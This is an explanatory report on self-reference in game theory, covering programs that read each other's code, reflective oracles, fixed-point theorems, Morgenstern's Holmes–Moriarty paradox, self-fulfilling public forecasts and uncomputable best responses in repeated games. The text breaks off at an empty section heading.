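# Reflective oracles, Löbian cooperation and self-reference in game theory

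## Background on games, programs and self-reference

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others choose. Participants therefore have reason to predict one another. This leads to self-reference, because a full prediction of an opponent has to include the opponent's prediction of the predictor. The same circularity appears in logic in the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), and in computer science in the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish.

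*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) begins by illustrating the difficulty with two programs that play Matching Pennies. Each player picks heads or tails; the first wins if the picks match, and the second wins if they differ. Both programs have unlimited computing power and each other's source code. The obvious plan is for the first program, A, to run the second, B, and return the same answer, while B runs A and returns the opposite. But then A starts a copy of B, which starts a copy of A, and so on forever, so neither program ever returns an answer.

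A program can also predict its opponent by analysing the opponent's code without running it, but this doesn't help in Matching Pennies. Suppose both programs are deterministic and predict correctly. If A returns heads, B predicts this and returns tails. But A predicts the tails and returns tails too, which contradicts the assumption that A returns heads. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction. The endless loop is a problem with prediction by simulation, but this contradiction rules out any method that would work for both players.

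Two research communities have worked on problems of this sort. The older one consists of academic game theorists, who are mostly economists, mathematicians and computer scientists. In the interview *Challenges and opportunities facing game theory and control* (2019), the control theorist Tamer Başar dated the start of the field to 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and counted ten Nobel prizes in economics for work mainly in game theory. The other is the safety community, the researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the online forum LessWrong and allied groups, who have studied idealized agents since about 2009 out of concern about artificial intelligence. Fallenstein and Taylor, who wrote *Reflective Oracles* at MIRI, objected that classical game theory treats players as special, since it gives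 each game an explicit list of players. In the real world, a player is a physical object like a rock or a cloud, and an agent meets its opponents as part of its surroundings.

### Two games and their equilibria

Formally, a game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game. If all players move once and at the same time, a strategy is a single action. Much of the argument in this field uses two small games. In the tables, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

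| Matching Pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against a given choice by the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the best response to everything, because it earns 4 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, a player may gain by switching, but only by a small amount, at most ε. The only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, which earns each player 1, although mutual cooperation would earn each of them 3.

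Matching Pennies has no equilibrium among its four cells, since in each one the loser would do better by switching sides. Game theorists therefore use mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over actions, and score them by expected payoff, the average weighted by the probabilities. Suppose the second player picks heads with probability q. The first player then expects q from heads and 1 − q from tails. If q is not one half, one action is strictly better, so the first player will take it and the second player will want to change strategy. If q is one half, both actions have the same expected payoff. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed, so in the unique equilibrium both players pick heads with probability one half and expect a payoff of one half. Prediction is now consistent, because each player can know the other's probabilities exactly and gain nothing from them,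 as they don't reveal which action the other will take.

A game can have more than one equilibrium, which matters later for any claim that players will find one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses the case of two hunters who each choose between deer and hare. Catching a deer takes both hunters and is worth 2 to each, a hare is worth 1 to whoever hunts it, and a hunter who goes after deer alone gets 0. Both hunting deer is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Since both outcomes meet the definition, some further mechanism has to lead the players to expect the same one.

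### Fixed points

A fixed point of a function is a value that the function maps to itself. Nachbar (2022), in *Fixed Point Theorems*, notes that economists can pose many existence questions as questions about fixed points, and the existence of a Nash equilibrium is one example.

By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous function from a compact, convex set to itself has a fixed point, meaning a point that the function maps to itself. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and in ordinary space it is compact if it is closed and bounded. In one dimension, the graph of such a function runs from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where input equals output. Both continuity and the shape of the set matter. A function on the interval from 0 to 1 that equals 1 below one half and 0 from one half upward jumps over the diagonal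 and has no fixed point. A half turn of a flat ring is continuous, but it moves every point of the ring because the center of rotation lies in the hole.

A player often has a set of best responses, because a player who is indifferent between two actions may take either or mix them. Kakutani's 1941 theorem covers this case, in which a function assigns a subset to each point and a fixed point is a point that belongs to its own subset. A fixed point exists whenever the underlying set is non-empty, compact and convex, every assigned subset is non-empty and convex, and the graph is closed (roughly, the assignment still holds when one passes to a limit). In Nachbar's example, the earlier discontinuous function is changed to equal 1 below one half, 0 above it, and the entire interval from 0 to 1 at one half, which makes one half a fixed point.

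That example has the same structure as Matching Pennies. If the first player picks heads with probability x, the second player's best response is heads when x is below one half, tails when it is above, and any mixture when it is exactly one half. The first player wants to match that response, so both players can be best-responding only when x is one half. Nachbar also tries filling the jump with just the two values 0 and 1. The assigned set is then no longer convex, and the fixed point disappears. In the game, this corresponds to letting an indifferent player choose heads or tails but not randomize between them.

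In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) used Kakutani's theorem to prove that every game with finitely many players and finitely many actions has an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. One combination of strategies counters another if each strategy in the first is a best response to what the other players do in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. The set of combinations that counter a given one is convex, because a mixture of best responses is again a best response, and the graph of this relation is closed, because expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that some combination counters itself. In *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, Glicksberg (1952) extended the theorem beyond finite-dimensional spaces, which becomes important when the unknown is an infinite list of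 probabilities.

### Programs that contain their own description

To prove that no program can do something, one needs an exact definition of a program. The standard one is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. A Turing machine has finitely many internal states, a tape divided into squares that each hold a symbol, and a finite table of rules. At each step the machine reads one square, and the table determines which symbol to write there, which way to move and which state comes next. The definition puts no limit on tape or time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that this makes negative results very strong, because if the model is a fair one, no computer that anyone could build can compute what no Turing machine can.

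Turing wrote the rule table of a machine in seven symbols and replaced each symbol with a digit, which gave each machine its own number. Logicians call such a code a Gödel number, after Kurt Gödel, who had coded formulas in a similar way. A universal machine takes another machine's number as input and imitates that machine step by step. For theoretical purposes, then, giving an opponent one's source code is the same as giving the opponent a number. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who had his players exchange Gödel numbers before the game.

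It may look impossible for a program to contain its own full source code, since the text would seem to need room for itself and then some. The way out is to store a template and fill it with its own quotation. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a set of course notes, has a two-line example in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a text with a hole marked by `%r`. The second line prints that text with a quoted copy of it in the hole, so the output is the same two lines. Programmers call this a quine. According to Arbital's *Quine*, an explanatory page from the safety community, Douglas Hofstadter coined the name in honour of the logician W. V. O. Quine. This technique lets a program apply any operation to its own text, not only printing. Stephen Kleene proved the general result, the recursion theorem, which Keller's *The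 Recursion Theorem* (2010) dates to 1938. According to the theorem, for any machine M that takes a description and an input, there is a machine that runs M on its own description and that input. The same technique yields two programs that each have access to the other's code, so the players in the opening example are legitimate mathematical objects.

### The halting problem and oracles

In this report, a diagonal argument is a proof that feeds a procedure its own description and reverses the answer. The model is the proof that no machine can solve the halting problem. Suppose that some machine H, given the number of any machine and an input, always determines correctly whether that machine halts on that input. We can then build a machine D that, given a number n, uses H to determine whether machine n halts on the input n. D loops forever if H's answer is yes and halts if the answer is no.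 When D runs on its own number, it therefore halts if H's answer is that it doesn't, and runs forever if H's answer is that it halts. H is wrong in both cases, so no such H exists.

Diagonalization is named after the diagonal of a table with a row for every machine and a column for every machine's description. Suppose a machine D reverses every entry on the diagonal. D has its own row in the table, and no entry is possible where that row crosses the diagonal, because the entry would have to be the reverse of itself. In Matching Pennies, the same contradiction arises between two programs. Program A copies the move it predicts B will make, and B reverses the move it predicts A will make. If both predictions are correct, B must play the opposite of its own move.

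The proof rules out only a machine that correctly predicts every program. A machine could still predict many programs correctly, and some are easy, such as one that ignores its input and returns heads. Much of the later work on programs that read each other concerns this kind of partial prediction.

In 1939 Turing described machines that can consult an oracle, a device that answers questions no machine can compute. *Alan Turing*, on the logic site Calculemus, quotes his only remark on its nature, that "it cannot be a machine", and treats the oracle as a mathematical tool for asking what would be computable if something else were. A halting oracle solves the halting problem for ordinary machines, but it doesn't solve the two players' problem. Fallenstein and colleagues note that a machine with a halting oracle can predict an ordinary machine but cannot, in general, predict another machine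 with the same oracle, because the diagonal argument also applies to machines with that oracle. They propose a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that use the reflective oracle itself and avoids contradiction by sometimes answering at random.

### Provability in Peano Arithmetic

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do. This requires a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference that lets a machine check whether a sequence of formulas is a proof. The standard choice is Peano Arithmetic, which has axioms for zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. Induction says that if a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every natural number. Programs can be encoded as numbers, so "program A cooperates with program B" can be written as a statement of arithmetic.

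Proofs also have Gödel numbers, so "x is a proof of y" becomes a relation between numbers, and "there is a proof of φ" becomes an arithmetical formula, which Barasz and colleagues write □φ. A search through all proofs will eventually find a proof of φ if one exists, but may never end if none does.

The diagonal lemma is arithmetic's version of quining. *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states that for any property expressible by a formula with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that the system proves "D holds if and only if D's number has the property". When the property is unprovability, D is Gödel's sentence G. If Peano Arithmetic proved G, it would also prove that G is provable, and hence that G is false. So if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because it is equivalent to its own unprovability. G resembles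 the liar sentence, but it results in a truth the system cannot prove rather than a contradiction. Gödel's second theorem adds that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Both results are relative to a system, since a stronger one may prove G, for instance by taking it as an axiom. By contrast, Löb's theorem of 1955 shows that a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable, and programs that cooperate by proof depend on this.

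### What different kinds of evidence can establish

An impossibility proof shows that nothing can meet all the conditions on a certain list, and the interesting question afterwards is usually which condition to give up. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, prove that no rule for adjusting play over time can satisfy a small set of requirements and also lead to Nash equilibrium in every game. They describe Nash's own theorem as "famously nonconstructive". This is the typical weakness of an existence proof, which shows less than a working program with a proof of how it behaves. Nash's theorem shows that an equilibrium exists without giving a practical way to find it or a reason to think that players would arrive at it.

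Experiments can't overturn a theorem, because they show only what particular players did under particular conditions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when a result differs from the prediction, the mistake may lie in the theory, in the game the experimenter used to model the situation, or in the story connecting the two. A citation is good evidence that an author knew of a work and thought it relevant, but not that the author agreed with it or needed it. For example, Barasz and colleagues cite Binmore for the exchange of Gödel numbers and add in a footnote that he rejects cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. A missing citation is even weaker evidence, since two people can find the same theorem independently.

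## Economists' paradoxes of perfect prediction, 1928 to 1954

In 1928, sixteen years before *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, Oskar Morgenstern published a book on why economists could not forecast the economy, which many of them hoped to do with new statistical methods. His main objection, as described in *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), was that people act on a forecast if it has enough authority, and their actions change the outcome it was about. Morgenstern thought this made social events different from natural ones. An astronomer's announcement doesn't change when an eclipse happens, but grain merchants who read that prices will fall next month may sell now, which makes prices fall this month instead.

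Morgenstern went further in a 1935 essay, "Perfect Foresight and Economic Equilibrium". Economists often assumed that everyone in a model had perfect foresight, and Morgenstern argued that this assumption contradicts itself. A passage in Uneasy Money's *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) makes clear that by "perfect" he meant unlimited. People with unlimited foresight would know what everyone else was going to do, even when those actions depended on what the others themselves foresaw.

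The example came from a Sherlock Holmes story by Arthur Conan Doyle. Holmes boards a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent, and sees his enemy Moriarty on the platform as the train pulls out. He expects Moriarty to follow on a faster hired train. The only stop on the way is Canterbury, and Moriarty will kill Holmes if both get off at the same station. In the story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train go past. Morgenstern asked what would happen if Moriarty were clever enough to expect this. Moriarty would stop at Canterbury, so Holmes would stay on to Dover, so Moriarty would go to Dover too, and so on. They might think for so long that they never acted, or the weaker thinker might as well give up before leaving London.

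This is the loop between programs A and B again, since Moriarty wants to match Holmes's choice and Holmes wants to differ. The case shows that people can't all have perfect foresight in every situation, but in some situations they can all predict correctly. For example, two hunters can each plan to hunt deer, correctly expect the other to do the same, and have no reason to change plans. In 1937 Friedrich Hayek distinguished perfect foresight from a weaker condition, correct foresight, in which each person's plans rest on accurate expectations of what the others plan to do. An economy may or may not be in this state, which doesn't require anyone to have unlimited powers of prediction.

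### The 1944 solution

John von Neumann published the minimax theorem in 1928, the same year as Morgenstern's book. The theorem shows that in a finite two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has an optimal strategy, often a mixed one. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, recounts a later quarrel over priority. In 1953 Maurice Fréchet proposed that Émile Borel, who had written on such games from 1921, deserved credit for starting game theory. Von Neumann replied that Borel had been unable to prove the theorem.

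In their 1944 book, von Neumann and Morgenstern applied the theorem to Holmes and Moriarty. The table gives the payoffs they assigned to Moriarty, which Holmes wants to minimize.

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty scores 100 if he catches Holmes at either station. He scores 0 if Holmes escapes at Canterbury, because Holmes is still in England, and −50 if Holmes escapes through Dover.

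Suppose Holmes goes to Dover with probability q. Moriarty then expects 100q from Dover and −50q + 100(1 − q), or 100 − 150q, from Canterbury. These must be equal in equilibrium, as in Matching Pennies, so 250q = 100 and Holmes should go to Dover with probability 0.4. Now suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability p. Holmes then expects to concede 100p − 50(1 − p), or 150p − 50, at Dover and 100(1 − p) at Canterbury. These are equal when 250p = 150, so Moriarty should go to Dover with probability 0.6.

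Moriarty therefore catches Holmes with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 at Dover and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 at Canterbury, or 48 per cent in all. Holmes gets away at Canterbury 36 per cent of the time and reaches the Continent 16 per cent of the time. These figures agree with the passage Carter quotes from the book, where a footnote describes Holmes as "as good as 48% dead" when the train leaves London. Von Neumann and Morgenstern add that the odds favour Moriarty. Since Moriarty catches Holmes slightly less than half the time, they must mean Moriarty's expected payoff, which is 0.48 × 100 − 0.16 × 50 = 40.

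Holmes usually avoids Dover, even though it offers the better escape, because Moriarty has more to lose there and so guards it more heavily. If both escapes scored 0, the game would be Matching Pennies with larger numbers, and both men would choose each station with probability one half.

As in that game, neither man gains anything by knowing the other's probabilities. Knowing them requires much less foresight than the economists Morgenstern discussed had assumed.

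### What mixed strategies leave unexplained

In a footnote, von Neumann and Morgenstern excused Conan Doyle for ignoring mixed strategies. In the story each man does what the theory makes more likely, as if 60 per cent were certainty, and they found it somewhat misleading that Holmes then wins outright. Carter objects that Conan Doyle made no mistake. The 48 per cent describes Holmes's prospects before the journey, but each man has to pick one station, and Holmes either lives or dies. The combination in the story is also the most likely of the four. Carter takes the footnote as a sign that von Neumann and Morgenstern had not fully absorbed their own theory, but it is weak evidence for that because it may be a joke.

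A more serious difficulty is why Holmes would follow the recommended probabilities at all. If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6, Holmes's expected loss is 40 at either station, so getting off at Canterbury for certain is as good as any mixture. Holmes's probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 matter only because Moriarty could exploit any others if he knew them. Holmes therefore has a reason to be unpredictable, but no reason to prefer either station or to follow the result of a random draw once he has made it.

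Some later game theorists read a mixed strategy as a belief. On this reading, nobody randomizes, and 0.6 measures Holmes's uncertainty about Moriarty. There is then no need to explain why anyone would randomize, but the reading doesn't explain how Moriarty chooses or why Holmes's uncertainty should have exactly this value. It also doesn't help if Moriarty can follow all of Holmes's reasoning, because Holmes then needs a source of chance that Moriarty can't predict.

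### Forecasts that remain true once published

Two papers from 1954 returned to Morgenstern's first problem, the published forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* studied the price of a commodity. Herbert Simon studied elections, in which voters may move towards the expected winner (a bandwagon effect) or the expected loser (an underdog effect). According to Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Simon learned of the problem from Hayek.

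Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which may affect them. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows if a forecaster publicly announces p, where p and R(p) are both between 0 and 1. A public forecast is correct if R(p) = p, so the forecaster needs a fixed point of R. Both papers used Brouwer's theorem to prove that one exists whenever R is continuous.

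Suppose that when a pollster publishes a forecast p, the candidate receives a vote share of 0.3 + 0.5p. If the pollster announces 50 per cent, the candidate gets 55 per cent, and the forecast is wrong because people heard it. Solving p = 0.3 + 0.5p gives p = 0.6, so a forecast of 60 per cent comes true. A self-confirming forecast can also exist with an underdog effect, where a higher forecast loses the candidate votes. If the share is 0.9 − 0.5p, that forecast is again 60 per cent.

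Now suppose some of the candidate's supporters stay at home whenever they hear that their side will get at least 50 per cent of the vote. The candidate gets 70 per cent after any forecast below 50 per cent and 40 per cent after any other forecast. No public forecast can be correct, because the drop from 70 to 40 per cent makes every forecast below 50 per cent too low and every other forecast too high.

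Holmes and Moriarty react in the same way. If someone announces to both men that Holmes will go to Dover with a probability above 0.4, Moriarty's best reply is to go to Dover, and Holmes, who can work this out, gets off at Canterbury. If the announced probability is below 0.4, Moriarty stops at Canterbury and Holmes goes to Dover. The announcement can come true only if it is exactly 0.4 and both men, who are then indifferent, happen to randomize in the right proportions. The continuity assumption of 1954 therefore excludes the case that troubled Morgenstern in 1935, unless the players can randomize, as reflective oracles do.

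The two proofs greatly influenced economics. John Muth built on them in 1961 when he introduced rational expectations, the assumption that people's expectations agree on average with the predictions of the economist's own model. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes the irony that Modigliani and Simon both viewed that theory negatively.

### Whether a forecaster could find the fixed point

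Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction, since a forecaster who can predict privately can also find a correct public forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that finding the public forecast takes much more knowledge. The price of a commodity depends on what suppliers expect, which depends partly on how far they believe the forecast. Each level of belief gives a different R and a different fixed point. The forecaster has to know how much the public trusts the forecaster as well as every equation of the model, so a correct public forecast may exist but be impossible to find.

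This difficulty does not show up in the election example. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses a model in which a forecast moves the true probability of an event part of the way towards itself. The formula 0.3 + 0.5p has this form, with a pull of one half and a starting value of 0.6. A pollster who knew the share the candidate would get without any forecast could announce it, and it would come true however strongly voters responded. This method does not work for commodity prices, because suppliers who expect a high price produce more, which lowers the price.

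A forecaster who doesn't know R could try announcing each outcome as the next forecast. This works in the election example, where forecasts starting from 0.5 go to 0.55, 0.575, 0.5875 and on towards 0.6, halving the error each time. But suppose the share is 1 − p. This function is continuous and has a fixed point at one half, yet a forecaster who starts at 0.3 will alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 forever. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, repeatedly retraining a statistical model on data it has influenced converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. For a single forecast, it is enough that the outcome always moves by at most some fixed fraction, below one, of the change in the forecast.

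People also learn from mistakes, which the 1954 models left out. In Palacio-Vera's own model, everyone revises their expectations after an error. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and "trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If a significant share of people are hermits, a forecaster who can make a correct private forecast can also make a correct public one, even without knowing how far people believe it. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even when no correct private one was possible, because the forecast brings about the outcome.

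Other critics have attacked the assumption of continuity. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* reports that Richard Henshel argued in 1995 that real social reactions are seldom continuous, so the theorem rarely applies. Critics also object that votes come in whole numbers, so a vote share can't vary continuously. This matters little in a large electorate if voters react at many different levels of the forecast, since the share then moves in small steps and some forecast will be nearly right. It is a serious problem if many voters react at the same threshold, such as one half. Simon was still publishing on the question in 1997, with *On the possibility of accurate public prediction*.

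Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the problem from a single price to a model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty. A statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo drops the continuity assumption and lets the forecaster randomize. The forecaster makes predictions over many rounds, corrects them in response to the outcomes, and finally draws at random from all the prediction rules it has used. Forecasts then match outcomes on average, with an error roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of rounds. The forecaster needn't know R, but people have to keep reacting in the same way, which is a strong assumption for national elections.

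In the example with the jump, a pollster could announce 49.9 per cent a third of the time and 50 per cent otherwise. Forecasts and outcomes would both average about 50 per cent, but every forecast would be wrong, by about 20 points in the first case and 10 in the second. Perdomo also proves that forecasts can pass every test of this kind and still be useless. For example, if an event happens with whatever probability the forecaster announces, a forecast of one half is perfectly calibrated but gives people no information, while a forecast of 1 would be equally correct and would make the event certain.

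Even a forecaster who knows the fixed point may not want to announce it. Forecasters are often paid by a strictly proper scoring rule, under which an honest forecast has the highest expected payment as long as the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that for every such rule there are cases with exactly one fixed point in which some other forecast earns more. The election formula is an example if we read it as the candidate's probability of winning and penalize the forecaster by the squared error. Announcing 0.6 is honest and has an expected penalty of 0.24. Announcing a probability of 1 raises the true probability only to 0.8, so the forecast is false, but the expected penalty falls to 0.20.

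## Impossibility proofs for players modelled as Turing machines

By the 1980s game theorists had many definitions of equilibrium and no agreement on which was right. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, wrote that it was easy to name at least ten for games in which moves reveal information, each with a serious case behind it. The second part of the paper (Binmore, 1988) explored what it would take to model rational players as computing machines. A definition of equilibrium identifies stable combinations of strategies but doesn't explain how a player works out what to do, whereas a machine must have a procedure for doing so. Machines also give an exact meaning to the idea that players know each other's minds, because they can exchange Gödel numbers before the game.

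Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) gives another reason to use machines. Suppose that every player has a type, a full description of how that player responds to opponents, and that opponents can read it as if it were, in Binmore's phrase, "written on his forehead". No set of types can contain every rule that assigns an action to each type of opponent, because k types and two actions give 2ᵏ such rules, which is more than k even when k is infinite. Programs avoid this problem because each is a finite text, and any program can take any other as its input.

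### The diagonal proof

Let each player in Matching Pennies be a machine that takes the opponent's number as input and prints heads or tails. Suppose there is a machine P for the first player that always prints an answer and always matches. We can refute this supposition by constructing a machine D for the second player.

1. D reads P's number.
2. D reconstructs its own number, which the recursion theorem allows.
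3. D runs P on D's number and waits for P's choice.
4. D prints the opposite.

P always prints an answer, so step 3 ends and D prints an answer too. The two answers differ, so P fails. Since D doesn't depend on P, the same D defeats every first player that answers against it. In Rubinstein's version, D gets its own number by going through a list of all machines until it finds itself.

Binmore claimed that a machine cannot both predict its opponents perfectly and take part in the game. The impossibility depends on the machine taking part. A spectator could run P and D and correctly report what each prints, because D does not react to the spectator. P's prediction fails because it determines P's move, and D's move depends on P's move.

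### What happens when a machine never answers

The proof assumes that P always answers. Program A in Fallenstein and colleagues' example, which we'll call the Copier, runs its opponent and returns the same result, but it doesn't always answer. The Copier matches every opponent that answers against it, while D differs from every opponent that answers against D. When the Copier plays D, they enter the endless loop and neither makes a move.

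The rules of Matching Pennies don't cover this case. Rubinstein therefore gives each player a default action, which counts as the player's move if the machine prints nothing. In Matching Pennies, exactly one player can have a machine that best-responds to every opponent, and the defaults decide which player that is. If both defaults are heads, the Copier matches every opponent, including D, because it prints nothing only when the opponent prints nothing too, and then both players default to heads. If the defaults differ, D wins against every opponent for the same reason.

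Rubinstein proves that both players have machines that best-respond to every opponent whenever the two defaults form a Nash equilibrium. In his example, the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to meet but prefer different places. Both have such a machine if their defaults are the same place, and neither does if their defaults differ. In Matching Pennies, no pair of defaults is an equilibrium, so only one player can benefit. The defaults don't matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a machine that always defects is a best response to everything. The impossibility result therefore depends on the game and on what happens to a player who never moves, which game theorists normally have no reason to specify.

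### Predicting some opponents but not others

D has to run P's program and then do something further, so it takes longer than P does. If every possible opponent prints its answer within a million steps, a machine with more time can run any of them to the end and respond perfectly. D isn't a counterexample, because against this machine it would need more than a million steps. Two players can't both have this advantage over each other, but one can, and the diagonal proof doesn't prevent a weather forecaster or a chess program from predicting slower or simpler systems well.

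Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, studied such restrictions systematically. Two agents use computable algorithms to play a game, and these algorithms are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Canning shows that the agents can act rationally if the games are limited to a natural subset of solvable games and the opponents to those who use rational algorithms, and that the outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible on many other domains of games and opponents, but each requires its own algorithm, and no algorithm is rational on all of them.

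The game in which two hunters choose between deer and hare shows how enlarging the domain of opponents can make a successful program fail. A hunter who runs the other's program and copies its choice does as well as possible against someone who always hunts deer or someone who always hunts hare. If the domain also includes another copying hunter, the two run each other's programs forever. A hunter who always hunts deer does well against another of the same kind, but badly against one who always hunts hare.

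Rubinstein credits many of the ideas in his chapter to Binmore's 1987 paper and Luca Anderlini's 1990 article on Church's thesis and game theory. Church's thesis holds that Turing machines can carry out every procedure we would intuitively call a computation, so the diagonal proof applies to any player who decides by following fixed rules.

Anderlini (1995) later used the same restriction to help explain how players might settle on one equilibrium among several. *Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games* considers games like the deer hunt, in which one outcome is best for everybody, and lets the players exchange messages before they play. When both the strategies and the small random errors in the model must be computable, the only equilibrium payoffs are those of the best outcome.

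### Repeated games and uncomputable best responses

Other results concern games that the same two players repeat forever. A player who knows the opponent's program can easily predict the opponent's next move by running the program on the history so far. It is harder to predict the distant consequences of the player's own moves.

Suppose the players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma and care only about their long-run average payoff. The second player's program treats the first player's moves in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on as answers to questions. Question n is whether machine n, run on its own number, halts with the output 0 or with some other output. Cooperating means 0 and defecting means another output. The program keeps running all these machines in the background. It cooperates until a machine's output shows that an answer was wrong, then defects forever. If a machine never halts, either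 answer will do.

A first player who answered every question correctly could defect in all the other rounds and earn 4 on average, the highest payoff in the game, since the questions become too rare to affect the average. So a best response exists, but no program can carry it out. Given any program for the first player, we can build a machine that, on input n, works out the program's answer to question n and prints something that makes the answer wrong. This machine has its own number, and the program answers the question about that number incorrectly. The second player eventually detects the error, and the first player earns at most 1 per round from then on.

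Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, credit Vicki Knoblauch with the first result of this kind, for long-run average payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Lance Fortnow and Duke Whang later strengthened it by finding a strategy that is fast to compute (it runs in polynomial time) but to which no computable response is even approximately optimal.

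Economists more often assume discounting, under which a payoff counts for less the later it arrives. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved that a large class of discounted games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, also has computable strategies without a computable best response. The example above does not prove this, because a machine may take so long to halt that the punishment hardly matters. Discounting does, however, allow a computable ε-best response, which comes within ε of the best achievable payoff, for any ε greater than zero. A program can try out every plan for a fixed number of opening rounds and follow the best one, with that number chosen so that all later payoffs together matter by less than ε.

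Earlier work had modelled players as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed amount of memory. Every strategy that an automaton can play has a best response that some automaton can play, but there may be no automaton that can find it. Nachbar and Zame wanted to repair this weakness. A Turing machine can always find the best response to an automaton, so the natural remedy was to let the players themselves be Turing machines. Their theorem shows that this creates a worse problem, because the best response to a Turing machine's strategy may be one that no Turing machine can play, let alone find.

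Dargaj and Simonsen characterised exactly which repeated games are affected when players care about long-run averages. A game is affected if some player can earn more than their minmax payoff, which is what they earn by responding as well as possible to the action that hurts them most. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can earn 4 but gets at most 1 against a defector, so the opponent can threaten to defect. Rock-Paper-Scissors is exempt because a player who knows the opponent's move can always win. The same criterion exempts repeated Matching Pennies, even though that game gives the clearest diagonal proof when each machine reads the other. Here only one machine reads, so it can run the opponent's program and win every round, and the opponent has no way to punish it.

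One may doubt that anybody would use such strange strategies, because in the example above the second player earns nothing against a perfect opponent, who defects almost all the time. *Discounted Repeated Games Having Computable Strategies with No Computable Best Response* (2022) accepts this objection and says the strategy is of interest only as part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, whose strategies remain in equilibrium after every possible history. Dargaj and Simonsen had already given conditions for this when payoffs are long-run averages. But if a strategy has no computable best response, any strategy in equilibrium with it must be uncomputable, so no two programs could play that equilibrium.

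### Best replies and equilibria

*All That I Have to Say Has Already Crossed Your Mind* (Koppl and Rosser, 2002) takes its title from Moriarty's words to Holmes in the story that Morgenstern had used. Its argument is easily mistaken for one about the computability of Nash equilibrium. In the comments on a blog post, *Computable Entrepreneurship* (2009), a reader dismissed an argument of Roger Koppl's, taking it to be about the "alleged non-computability of Nash equilibrium" in Matching Pennies. Koppl replied that he had called the best reply uncomputable, not the equilibrium, and pointed to the 2002 article.

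Koppl was right that the claims differ. Anyone can compute the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, which is to pick heads with probability one half. The diagonal proof shows that no machine that always halts can compute a best reply to every program it might face. This is a good argument against the view that players reach equilibrium by each working out the other's choice through pure reasoning and responding to it. It is a much weaker argument against the view that people reach equilibrium through habit or trial and error, which requires no general method for predicting opponents.

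Prasad (2009), in *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games*, likewise finds that best responses may be uncomputable in games with computable equilibria, but that approximate equilibria and error-prone responses are computable. Matching Pennies shows why approximation helps. Suppose that a program wants to match its opponent and receives ever better estimates of the probability q that the opponent will pick heads. If q is exactly one half, the program must still stop after finitely many estimates and choose, say, heads. The same estimates could have come from a q very slightly below one half, for which tails is the only best reply. No program can avoid every such mistake, but when q is near one half the mistake barely lowers the expected payoff.

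### Replies from economists

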